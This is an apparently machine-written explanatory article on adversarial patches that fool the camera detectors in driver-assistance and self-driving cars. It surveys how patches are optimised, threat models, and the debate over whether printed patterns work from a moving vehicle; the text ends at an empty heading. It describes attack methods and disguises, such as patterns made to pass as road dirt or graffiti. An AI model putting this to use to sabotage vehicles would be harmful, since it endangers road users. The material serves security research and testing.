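# Adversarial patches in physical scenes as an attack on driving perception

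## Camera perception in cars and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area, that is optimised to mislead a computer vision model regardless of its surroundings. On a road sign, or on the surface of an object in a simulator, it can make a model miss a real object or report one that does not exist. Patches are a type of adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Driving is the application that worries people most, because cars with driver assistance already steer and brake partly on the output of such models. A patch's effect on a car depends on how the car processes camera images before it brakes.

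### From one camera frame to the brakes

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacking and defending driving software, divides the software's conventional design into perception (finding the objects, lanes and lights around the car), localisation (working out where the car is), prediction (estimating how nearby objects will move) and planning (choosing a path and a speed). A controller then turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

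Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, assembled a chain of this kind for their experiments. When a frame arrives, the detector draws a box around the sign and attaches a label and a score. The tracker links that box to boxes from earlier frames using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's position from noisy measurements. Once the tracker has picked up the sign, it may keep it even if the detector misses it in one frame. The planner, taken from Baidu's driving platform Apollo, decides that the car must stop at the line. One controller works out how hard to brake and another keeps the car in its lane. The car slows, the sign appears larger in the next frame, and the process repeats.

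Errors also pass down the chain, although a tracker may compensate for a brief mistake by the detector. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the spread of perception errors into planning and control among the main weaknesses of the conventional design, along with its dependence on hand-written rules. These weaknesses are part of why researchers have been shortening the chain.

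An end-to-end driver is a learned system that maps sensor data to a path or to controls without a separate detector. It does not have to produce a list of boxes, so there may be no "stop sign" entry for an attacker to remove or an engineer to check. A vision-language driver uses a model trained on both images and text to interpret the scene or choose the action. Hu and colleagues write this as aₜ = H(F(x)). The input x at time t consists of camera images, the car's speed and steering angle, and perhaps an instruction in words. F is the vision-language model, and H is a smaller part that converts F's internal representation into an action aₜ, such as a series of points the car should pass through. In some designs the model produces the action directly. In others it works slowly in the background and supplies guidance, such as a written rationale, to a faster planner that computes the path.

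The balance between these designs has shifted quickly. In 2022 Shen and colleagues reported that industry relied overwhelmingly on the modular chain and kept end-to-end systems for demonstrations. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on efficient vision-language drivers, describes the field in its related-work section as having moved from chained modules to end-to-end models. Most patch research, though, has focused on the detector.

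### What a detector computes

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a detector whose descendants appear throughout the literature on patches. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and a single neural network predicts a few candidate boxes for each cell. Each box has a position, a width, a height and a confidence score, which represents the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by how closely the box fits that object. For each cell, the network also predicts the probability that an object there, if there is one, belongs to each class, such as car, person or sign. The original version used a 7 × 7 grid with two boxes per cell, so every image produced 98 candidate boxes.

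The detector multiplies a box's confidence by a class probability to get the score for that class. If a box around the stop sign has confidence 0.9 and the probability of "stop sign" is also 0.9, the score is 0.81. The software discards every box that scores below a set threshold, removes near-duplicates that cover the same object, and passes the rest to the tracker. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each one, but they also end by applying a threshold to the scores.

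An attacker can therefore make the detector miss a sign without making the sign look like something else. If the attacker lowers the confidence to 0.5 and leaves the class probability at 0.9, the score falls to 0.45, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 discards the box.

### How a gradient finds the pixels to change

Engineers train a network by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each of the network's weights. Each slope gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. During training, all the weights are repeatedly adjusted by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss.

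An attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and computes slopes for the pixels instead. A colour image of 416 × 416 pixels holds 519,168 numbers, and one backward pass through the network gives a slope for each of them. Each slope measures how much the "stop sign" score would change if, for example, a pixel were made slightly redder. The attacker adjusts the pixels to lower the score, runs the network again, recomputes the slopes and repeats, without needing to understand what the network has learned.

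In the classic adversarial example every pixel may change, but only by a tiny amount, so that a person notices nothing. A patch reverses the bargain. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, put the basic optimisation in one line:

ẑ = arg min_z L( f( x ⊙ (1 − m) + z ⊙ m ), t )

Here x is the original image, z holds the patch's pixels and f is the model under attack. The mask m equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The expression inside f is the original image with the patch pasted over one region. The attacker's goal is t, for example "no pedestrian", and L is a loss that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to that goal. The attacker searches for the patch ẑ with the smallest loss. After each step the attacker clips z to values that a pixel can take,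 which is the only limit on z.

A patch from this formula fits one picture in one position. To get a pattern that works on a street, attackers minimise the average loss over many backgrounds and views.

### The 2017 patch

That averaging and the decision to stop hiding the change both come from *Adversarial Patch*, a short 2017 paper by Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google. Earlier work had already put adversarial patterns on spectacle frames and stop signs, but tailored each pattern to a particular face or object. Brown and colleagues wanted one sticker that would work in any scene. They pasted a candidate patch into random photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, and optimised it to raise the average log probability of a class they had chosen in advance, "toaster".

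In their best-known demonstration, an image classifier called VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was placed next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues' less famous measurements matter more for cars. They compared a patch optimised on five classifiers and tested on the same five, a patch optimised on a single classifier, a patch optimised on four and tested on a fifth, and an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control. They tested each size of patch on 400 images. All the optimised patches were far more effective than the ordinary picture, which rules out the explanation that any picture of a toaster would do. The attack transferred much less well to software from outside the laboratory. The printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a large part of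 the picture.

Brown and colleagues suspected that the patch exploits how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a detector, which reports many objects at once, to label the patch "toaster" and the other objects as usual.

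That guess proved too optimistic. *DPatch* (2018) applied the idea to detectors within a year, and Saha and colleagues then tested whether a patch could affect objects it does not touch. They pasted a square covering less than 6% of the image into the top-left corner, used only images in which no object of the targeted class overlapped it, and optimised it to stop YOLOv2 detecting that class. Mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, fell from 76% to 55%, while a plain white square and a square of random noise did not lower it. This showed that a patch can disrupt detection elsewhere in the image. Unlike the toaster sticker, however, this patch was optimised to suppress other objects, and it was tested only in digital images, with no camera involved.

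### Why a small area is enough

Contrast is the simplest part of the explanation. A patch can use the full range from black to white at every point it covers, so each of its pixels can affect the model's output much more than a pixel in a perturbation that must stay invisible, which has to combine thousands of tiny changes.

The second part is how far a pixel's effect reaches. Each internal value in a vision network depends on a region of the image called its receptive field, which is very large in deep networks. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) examined ResNet-50, a widely used classifier whose last feature layer has receptive fields of 483 × 483 pixels. A small patch anywhere in the picture falls inside most of them. The researchers covered 3% of the pixels with a patch and checked which class each location would have predicted on its own. On photographs from ImageNet,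 a large public collection, the share of wrong local predictions rose from 60% to 84%, and the network's final answer was wrong 99.9% of the time. They add that a patch inside a receptive field does not automatically control the resulting value, because a pixel's influence drops steeply away from the field's centre.

Wide receptive fields give a detector context that helps it avoid mistaking background for objects. Redmon and colleagues presented YOLO's use of the whole image as a strength, and YOLO made less than half as many of these errors as Fast R-CNN, a leading rival at the time. When Saha and colleagues simply narrowed the filters in YOLOv2's later layers, accuracy on ordinary images became poor.

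A patch can also exploit how the network combines local evidence. ResNet-50 averages over all locations, so one extreme value can outweigh the rest. If 48 of 49 locations each give the true class 2 points and the one under the patch gives a false class 100, the false class wins by 100 to 96. Xiang and colleagues found that patches do produce abnormally large local values for the wrong class in real networks.

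Transformers, the newer architecture behind most vision-language models, combine evidence differently but are also vulnerable to patches. They use attention, in which the representation of each image region mixes in information from all the others, with weights that sum to one. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) optimised patches to draw nearly all of that weight. A patch covering 0.5% of the image cut the accuracy of some transformer classifiers to 0% and the mean average precision of DETR, a transformer-based detector, to below 3%. The researchers had full access to the models and kept the patch in one fixed place, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

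### The terms of an attack and of a test

Nearly all the results above come from patches pasted into digital images. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks from physical ones. A digital, or pixel-level, attack alters the image after the camera has taken it, while a physical attack alters the scene in front of the lens or interferes with the imaging itself. Any claim about a patch also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

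Attacks on detectors are mostly either hiding attacks or appearing attacks. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, as when the detector returns no box for a stop sign at a junction. An appearing attack makes the model detect an object that is not there, as when it mistakes a poster on a fence for a stop sign and the car brakes on an open road. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) notes that an attacker can hide an object by pushing either the box confidence or the class probability below its threshold. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) targets the confidence, using patterns that suppress the "is there any object here" score in a range of detectors. Zhao and colleagues stress that fooling a few frames achieves little, because a moving car takes a new picture many times a second and the pattern has to work in most of them.

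A white-box attacker knows the target model's weights and can compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, so they usually optimise the patch on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against other models. For example, a patch optimised on a public version of YOLO transfers if it also hides the sign from a car whose maker has published nothing. Shen and colleagues use a middle category, grey-box, for attackers who lack the weights but may still have other information, such as the model's confidence scores. Two thirds of the attacks in their 2022 survey assumed white-box knowledge.

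Results also depend on whether they are measured at the component level or the system level. Component-level tests measure one model's output, such as the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, while system-level tests measure what the whole vehicle does, such as whether it ran past the stop line. "Attack success rate" can refer to either, so a percentage means little until the reader knows whether it counts frames or drives. Wang and colleagues reproduced an attack that succeeded against its detector 71% of the time, fed those misses into their full driving chain in a simulator, and found no stop-sign violations in ten runs at each of three speeds.

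A test can be open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the images are fixed beforehand, so a decision by the software to swerve does not change the next frame. The simplest example is running a detector on a folder of street photographs. *Off the Rails* (2026) also uses fixed images, from recorded driving logs, to test patches on end-to-end planners. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change the next image. If a patch on the road makes a car drift left, its camera then captures the patch from a new angle, which may strengthen the effect or end it. *AD²* (2026), a closed-loop study of end-to-end drivers, criticizes existing analyses for not following a disturbance through the whole control pipeline to its effect on safety.

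## Editing pixels and editing the street

Pixel-level and physical attacks imply two attackers, a pixel attacker and a street attacker, who differ mostly in what they can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this the attacker's capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The difference matters when reading results because success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the world, points out.

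### The two attackers in symbols

Let xₜ be the frame that the camera takes at time t. The pixel attacker replaces it with

x′ₜ = xₜ + dₜ, where |dₜ| ≤ ε for every number in the frame.

The budget ε is often 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The attacker may choose a different dₜ for every frame and every camera.

The street attacker chooses one pattern p before the car arrives. The camera then receives

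xₜ = R(sceneₜ, p).

Here sceneₜ is everything around the car at that moment, including the car's own position. R stands for the effects of perspective, light, the lens, the sensor and the camera's image processing between the pattern and the finished image. The printer, the surface and the attacker's willingness to leave something odd in public limit p, instead of an ε.

*Off the Rails* formulates both attacks against the same planners in much this way, but it replaces R with a simpler operator that pastes the patch into a recorded image. Its "physical" attack therefore still edits the image after the camera has captured it.

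Having to commit to one pattern costs the street attacker something even before light and perspective come in. Write G for how well a frame serves the attacker, and suppose for a moment that both attackers choose from the same set of patterns. Then

max_p Σₜ G(sceneₜ, p) ≤ Σₜ max_pₜ G(sceneₜ, pₜ).

The left side is the best total that a single pattern can reach, and the right side is the best total when the attacker can switch patterns between frames. The right side is never smaller, because an attacker who can switch can still use the same pattern in every frame. In an example with two frames and three patterns, pattern A scores 10 in the first frame and 0 in the second, B scores 0 and then 10, and C scores 6 in both. An attacker who can switch uses A and then B for a total of 20, while one limited to a single pattern does best with C, for a total of 12.

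Experimental results are consistent with the inequality. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that patches made for a single image are stronger than universal ones. In *Off the Rails*, a patch caused collisions in 13.6% of scenarios on one planner, while per-frame pixel changes caused them in 38.4%. The paper attributes this gap to the same effect, though the two attacks also differ in which pixels they can change and by how much.

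### What each attacker needs

| | Pixel attacker | Street attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Up to ε on every pixel, new in each frame | One pattern on one surface, in any printable colour |
| Goal | A wrong output in a chosen car at a chosen moment | A wrong output over many frames, in whichever cars pass |
| Access | The camera feed, the car's computer or stored images | The road, the roadside or another vehicle |
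| Knowledge | Usually the model's weights | The model or a similar one, plus the place and the car's approach |
| Timing | Can respond to each frame, if the computation is fast enough | Must commit before the car arrives |
| Visibility | Hidden from people in the car and in the street | In plain view, so it needs a disguise |
| Cost | Breaking into a computer | Printing and fixing the pattern, and perhaps a car to test on |
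| Traces | Altered software or files, nothing in the street | The object itself, until someone removes it |

Attackers who edit pixels and attackers who edit the street have almost the same goals. Shen and colleagues sort these into safety hazards such as collisions, breaches of traffic rules, and leaving the vehicle stuck, for instance in front of an obstacle that is not there. Either attacker can aim for any of them. If a person is supervising the car, the attack also has to work before that person can react. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues attacked automated lane centering with a patch on the road surface. They counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard.

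*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) most clearly defines the street attacker as someone who can't hack the software or modify the car but can change what its sensors perceive. In *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (2025), Chi, Msahli and colleagues say they think this attacker has an advantage, because the physical world leaves more room to operate covertly, whereas defenders usually have the advantage in the digital sphere. That seems right as far as access goes, since a carmaker can secure its computers but not the roadside.

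Papers differ in how much they assume the street attacker knows. Sato and colleagues assume the attacker can buy or rent the same model of car and reverse-engineer its software. Chi and colleagues instead assume that the networks in commercial cars are confidential, so the attacker uses an open-source substitute and infers the sensors from public information about the car. In both cases, the street attacker needs information that a pixel attacker does not need. For example, Sato and colleagues give their attacker a model of how the car moves and camera frames from the target road, and they assume the victim drives at the speed limit.

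The pixel attacker's freedom to respond to every frame is partly theoretical. In *Off the Rails*, crafting a perturbation took one to two seconds on a consumer graphics card. The steering figures that Sato and colleagues give for OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, imply a new camera frame every 50 milliseconds. At that rate, the computation is 20 to 40 times too slow for a live feed. An intruder would need faster hardware or a method that needs less computation, or would have to prepare one fixed change in advance, which gives up the advantage that the inequality describes. Wei and colleagues note that printed patterns are hard to update but projected light is easier to change, so some street attackers can adapt a little.

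Neither kind of attack takes much computing. One patch took 10 to 15 minutes on the same graphics card. The main difficulty in editing pixels is getting into a computer, while in editing the street it is making something that survives outdoors and does not look like an attack. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) observe in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that most people would take a few stickers on a stop sign for vandalism, whereas a printed poster over the whole sign would look highly suspicious. Sato and colleagues made their pattern resemble dirt on a repaired stretch of road and left the lane lines legible. Disguises like these limit which patterns the attacker can use.

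The two attacks also leave different traces. A patch stays up until someone removes it, and every passing camera may record it. A pixel change leaves the street untouched, so investigators would have to find it in the car's software or in stored frames. Whether the stored frames contain it depends on where along the feed the car records them.

### When pixel access is realistic

*Off the Rails* describes its pixel attacker as someone who intercepts the camera feed before it reaches the driving system. Such an attacker could exist but would probably have simpler options. Carlini and colleagues mention flipping bits in the network's weights and causing errors in the data processing, but set both aside as outside the study of adversarial examples. An intruder who controls the feed also has little reason to keep the changes within ε, because nobody in a moving car compares the frames with the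 view outside.

The bounded attack makes more sense for someone who can access the images but not the controls, and who expects a person or a monitoring program to check the images. For example, an attacker might alter stored driving footage that engineers later review, though this would mislead an analysis and not a moving car. In their survey, Shen and colleagues excluded papers that assume digital changes without showing how an attacker could make them in a vehicle. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) also calls changes to the whole image unrealistic as a model of physical attacks, since a physical attacker usually works with stickers or paint.

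Transparent films placed in front of the lens are a borderline case, which Wei and colleagues include among physical attacks. A film can affect the whole image, as editing pixels can, but it has to be physically feasible, it cannot change from frame to frame, and someone has to touch the car to fit it.

None of this makes pixel attacks useless, because the person with the easiest access to camera data is the tester. Carlini and colleagues give a standard measure of worst-case robustness, which is the average, over many images x with correct answers y, of

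max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x.

Here f is the model and L is its training loss. For each recorded image, the tester looks for the most damaging change within the budget. The attacker in this formula is hypothetical. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) notes that this is true of threat models in general, and that whether real attackers resemble the hypothetical one is a separate question.

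Adversarial search helps testers find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so testers could hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but a search aimed at failure might find the fault directly. If a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence that ordinary bad luck will not cause a failure within the same budget. It is not proof, because in practice nobody can compute the maximum exactly, and a better search may find what an earlier one missed. The definition is also precise enough for two laboratories to run the same test on the same recordings and compare their models.

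### Neither attack contains the other

Neither of these tests covers both attackers, so a carmaker can't run the harder one and skip the other. Take the 416 × 416 colour image from before, which has 519,168 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The pixel attacker may change all of them by up to 8. A patch over 1% of the image covers a square of about 42 × 42 pixels, or some 5,200 numbers, and the attacker may set each of those to any value in that range.

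Which of the two has more power depends on how one measures it. The largest change to a single number is 8 for the pixel attacker and 255 for the patch. If one adds up all the changes, the pixel attacker comes out ahead, with about 4.2 million steps against at most 1.3 million. If one adds up the squares of the changes, which gives more weight to large ones, the patch is ahead again, with up to 338 million against 33 million. (The figures for the patch assume that every number under it swings from one extreme to the other. Over a mid-grey surface the sum of squares is about 85 million, still more than double.)

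A patch that turns a single black pixel white exceeds the pixel attacker's budget, and a faint change across the sky falls outside the patch's border, so neither attacker can produce all the images the other can. The exception is a pixel attacker with an unlimited budget, who can produce any image, including the one the camera would have recorded with a patch in view. But that attacker can only alter the feeds they control, while a patched board by the road is also in front of the car's other sensors and those of the next car.

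Wu and colleagues measured how this affects trained models. They took a small network that classifies cropped pictures of 16 kinds of American traffic sign and hardened it in two ways. They trained one version on images with bounded pixel changes and the other on images in which a rectangle covering about 5% of the picture held the content that most harmed classification. They then attacked the versions with pixel changes and with simulated stickers on stop signs. The table gives the share of signs each version still classified correctly.

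| Training | Under pixel changes of 8/255 | Under stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.7% | 25% |
| On pixel changes | 86.8% | 42.5% |
| On rectangles | 46.9% | 81.5% |

Each kind of training helped greatly against its own attack and only somewhat against the other. The first column covers all the signs in the test and the second only 40 stop signs, so the numbers are best compared within each column. The difference was larger in face recognition, where a network trained on rectangles stayed 97.8% accurate when patches covered a tenth of the picture but fell to 0% under pixel changes of 8/255. According to the researchers, this is because training on rectangles is designed for attacks that alter a small part of the scene, while the pixel attack alters all of it.

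Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to bounded pixel changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails the pixel test will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. The face network seems to be a counterexample, since it failed the pixel test completely but withstood nearly all the patches. It might still have failed against some other realistic attack, and Wu and colleagues only simulated their stickers and patches on digital images. Even so, a tester cannot predict how a model will do against patches from its score on pixel changes, whether that score is good or bad.

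Training on both attacks at once is the obvious remedy, but it may leave a model less robust to each one than separate training would. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in a simple statistical setting, a model must give up some robustness to one type of change to gain robustness to another. In their experiments, models trained against several attacks together were also less robust than models trained against each attack separately. They studied several kinds of bounded pixel change and small spatial shifts, not patches, so their results don't establish whether the same trade-off applies to stickers on signs.

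### Why the patch has to be in the scene

A tester has to apply R to learn what p does to a car. Pasting p into recorded frames applies only part of R, and only crudely. It leaves out four things, and each is a reason to use environment modification, which means changing the object itself, on a road or in a simulator, and letting the camera take the picture.

**Perspective.** In an image from a camera with a focal length of f pixels, an object of width W at distance Z is f × W / Z pixels wide. With f = 1,000, a pattern 0.6 metres across on a sign is 15 pixels wide at 40 metres and 60 pixels wide at 10 metres, so fine detail visible at 10 metres is lost at 40. A pattern on the road surface changes shape as well as size. If the same camera is 1.5 metres above the ground, a one-metre square on the road with its near edge 30 metres ahead appears about 33 pixels wide and less than 2 pixels tall.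 At 10 metres it is 100 pixels wide and about 14 tall.

If a second camera sees the same square, it records another shape at the same instant. A pixel attacker could change each of these images independently, but the street attacker's images all come from one p, and the geometry determines how the views relate to each other. A tester who resizes a rectangle by eye, or to fit a box drawn around a vehicle, gets the distance roughly right but can easily miss the slant of the surface. The views from two cameras may then show patterns that no single object could produce.

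Real attacks run into these limits early. Brown and colleagues advised people who printed their toaster sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) first tested its patches by pasting them into photographs. For the simulated driving that followed, the researchers chose trucks as the targets because the patches were regular in shape and suited flat placement. A flat rectangle can be pasted anywhere in a digital image, but it doesn't fit properly on a car's curved doors.

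A patch pasted into an image keeps its colours whatever the weather, but a printed one reflects part of the light that falls on it, so its appearance changes with the lighting. Suppose that in full sun its white areas give a reading of 240 and its black areas 15, on a sensor that responds in proportion to the light. In a shadow that lets through a quarter of the light, the readings drop to 60 and about 4, and the contrast shrinks from 225 steps to 56. Cameras adjust their exposure to the whole scene, which does little for one shaded sign on a sunny street. The "free choice over 1% of the image" in the earlier comparison is therefore an upper limit that a street attacker never quite reaches. Chi and colleagues also list colour loss in printing and changes in the background, and Wei and colleagues add distortion by the lens and the camera's processing.

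Objects can also block the camera's view of a real patch. A cyclist who rides past a patched sign hides part of the pattern for some frames. If the tester pastes the patch on top of each recorded frame, the patch covers the cyclist instead, which is a different attack from putting a patch on the sign.

Many self-driving cars also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Chi and colleagues point out that camera images and lidar data are so different that an adversarial example made for one will not mislead the models behind both. When a patch is physically part of the scene, every sensor measures the same object, but a test that edits only the camera recording can understate or overstate the danger. Suppose an attacker props a printed board beside the road to make the car detect a stop sign that is not there. The lidar would register a solid board, which might support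 the false detection. If the board is only edited into the camera recording, the lidar data show empty air at that spot, a contradiction that the real attack would not produce. A thin sticker meant to hide a parked van, on the other hand, does not stop the lidar from measuring the van's shape, so a test that looks only at the camera's output overstates the danger to a car that uses both sensors.

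**The car's own reaction.** Let uₜ be the steering and braking that the software chooses after seeing xₜ. The next scene then depends on that choice:

sceneₜ₊₁ = F(sceneₜ, uₜ), and xₜ₊₁ = R(sceneₜ₊₁, p).

F stands for the motion of the car and everything around it. The pattern now affects the next frame both because it is in view and because it has already moved the camera by changing how the car steers. A recording contains only frames from the path the car actually drove, so it lacks the frames the camera would capture once the software steers differently.

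Sato and colleagues' attack on lane centering shows how small steering errors can build up over successive frames. The car they studied limits how fast the steering can turn. Even if one fooled frame made the software demand a 90-degree turn of the steering, the car could complete at most 1.25 degrees of it before the next frame arrived. At 45 miles per hour, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. Leaving a highway lane takes 0.735 metres of sideways movement, which at 0.3 millimetres a frame would need 2,450 frames, or about two minutes. Their patches moved the car that far in less than a second on average, or fewer than 20 frames, because each wrong correction added to the steering angle left by the one before. An attack with a negligible effect in any single frame can therefore be serious over a sequence, provided that the pattern still fools the software as the car's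 position changes.

To avoid driving the road again for every candidate pattern, they computed how far the car would have moved and warped the recorded frames to match. This is a sensible compromise for a shift of a few tens of centimetres on a flat road. But warping cannot show anything the original camera did not record, such as the far side of a parked lorry, or how other drivers would respond.

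This last reason also applies to an attacker who edits pixels in a live feed, since those edits change where the car goes. Some test platforms therefore run both kinds of attack in a closed loop. *MetAdv* (2025) does this using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and can connect the simulation to physical vehicles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, citing the gap that Wang and colleagues found between fooling a detector and changing what the vehicle does.

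A closed loop alone does not solve the other three problems. If a tester pastes a patch onto each frame that a simulator renders, the car will react to it, but the pattern may still cover passing traffic that should block it from view, stay equally bright in shade and be missing from the simulated lidar data. To avoid this, the tester has to attach the pattern to the simulated sign or truck before the simulator renders the scene.

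## Three views of the danger

Researchers who agree on how a patch works still disagree about how dangerous it is. Some see patches as a practical danger to cars that steer and brake by camera. Others think the danger is overstated, either because printed patterns fail in front of a moving camera or because a saboteur has easier options. A third group accepts that the weakness is real but objects that most studies measured only the model's output, not how the vehicle behaved.

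### The case for taking patches seriously

A street attacker needs only a cheap print, not access to a car, and one patch can affect many cars. Carmakers usually install the same software on every car of a given model, so a pattern that works on one should work on the rest. Suppose 2,000 cars a day pass a patched sign and 5% of them run a vulnerable detector. The attacker then gets 100 attempts a day from one print, and only one has to cause a serious failure.

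The pattern can also pass for ordinary vandalism. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) restricted their pattern to shapes that resemble graffiti or odd lighting. A driver can still read a stop sign marked this way and has little reason to report it.

In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) also call adversarial examples "a huge risk" to automated driving. But they describe the alterations as imperceptible to people, and patches are visible, so their warning applies more to adversarial attacks in general than to stickers on signs.

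### The claim that a moving car is safe

The best-known argument for the opposite view is *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017). Researchers had already shown that printed adversarial images could fool a network, but they had taken only one close-up photo of each. A car sees a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, so Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested whether the effect would last.

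The University of Illinois team photographed stop signs from the passenger window of a car. They cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign and altered each one with three gradient methods so that YOLO would detect nothing. YOLO detected at most 3% of the altered digital crops. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away. The table shows how often YOLO detected each kind of print.

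| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in 20 small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search that also keeps the change small | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the most effective method cut detection by more than half, but it had no effect at a metre and a half. Lu and colleagues concluded that the camera could no longer resolve the fine detail the attack depended on.

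They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign, mounted a camera on the windscreen of a Lincoln and drove towards the sign several times while YOLO processed two frames a second. The altered signs rarely caused an error. In one drive, YOLO labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and got all the others right. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames, and that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

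The experiment was less decisive than the paper's title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the *unaltered* prints at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to make detection worse. Lu and colleagues had also optimised each pattern for one image, without trying to make it work at other distances, and they acknowledged that their method wasted effort on parts of YOLO's output that had nothing to do with the sign. However, they allowed much larger changes than usual, which should have helped the attack.

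One of Lu and colleagues' own results is evidence against their view. They made a second set of patterns against a traffic-sign classifier, and these were coarser. Those made with the one-step method reduced YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at a metre and a half, so the attack was stronger at the greater distance. Lu and colleagues concluded from this that a pattern works best at a particular distance, which left open whether someone could make one that works over a wider range of distances.

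### The replies

Athalye (2017) answered the claim about self-driving cars within days, in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post published by OpenAI on 17 July 2017. He agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. When an altered picture of a cat was enlarged by 0.2%, the classifier recognised the cat again. But when he optimised the picture over many random sizes, rotations and shifts, the classifier still classified it as a desktop computer under all of them. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, presented the general result that an attacker can make adversarial examples that work across a whole range of transformations. This weakened the hope that a changing viewpoint would be enough protection, though Athalye's demonstration used a classifier, not a detector.

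Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues replied next with *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018, first circulated in 2017). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving vehicle. In 84.8% of the frames, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the group's early videos. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they reported in October that both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Their explanation was that the group's classifier had received pictures already cropped to the sign and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes most of the variation in size and slant. A detector has to find the sign itself and never places its box quite accurately, so the pattern falls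 in a slightly different position each time. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

That changed in December, and Lu's own team was among the first to do it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised patterns over frames from many videos, stuck the printed signs onto a real one and drove past. With trees behind the sign, Faster R-CNN detected the brighter print of their most extreme pattern in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign, even though the ordinary sign was smaller. Against the sky at close range, it detected the same print in 22 of 24 frames. Two milder patterns fooled it only occasionally, and patterns confined to part of the sign mostly failed even in digital tests. Lu and colleagues concluded that detectors have some natural protection because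 they need to find the box around an object.

In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described a short video in which YOLO detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close to it, which they thought would probably be too late to brake. In their full 2018 paper on detectors, a poster covering the sign made YOLOv2 miss or mislabel it in 72.5% of outdoor frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not designed it to attack, in 40.2% of outdoor frames.

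Lu and colleagues had proposed a majority vote across frames as a safeguard. If the failures are spread evenly over the approach, the vote would miss the sign when the detector fails in 63.5% or 72.5% of frames, but would still detect it at 40.2%. Real systems use trackers, which tolerate more missed frames than a vote does. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes an attack harder but that carefully made examples still succeed.

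The broad claim that no printed pattern can fool a detector from a range of viewpoints lasted about five months. A narrower claim has held up better, namely that such patterns are hard to make, that they need conspicuous changes, and that the same print can work in front of trees but fail against the sky.

### Would an attacker bother?

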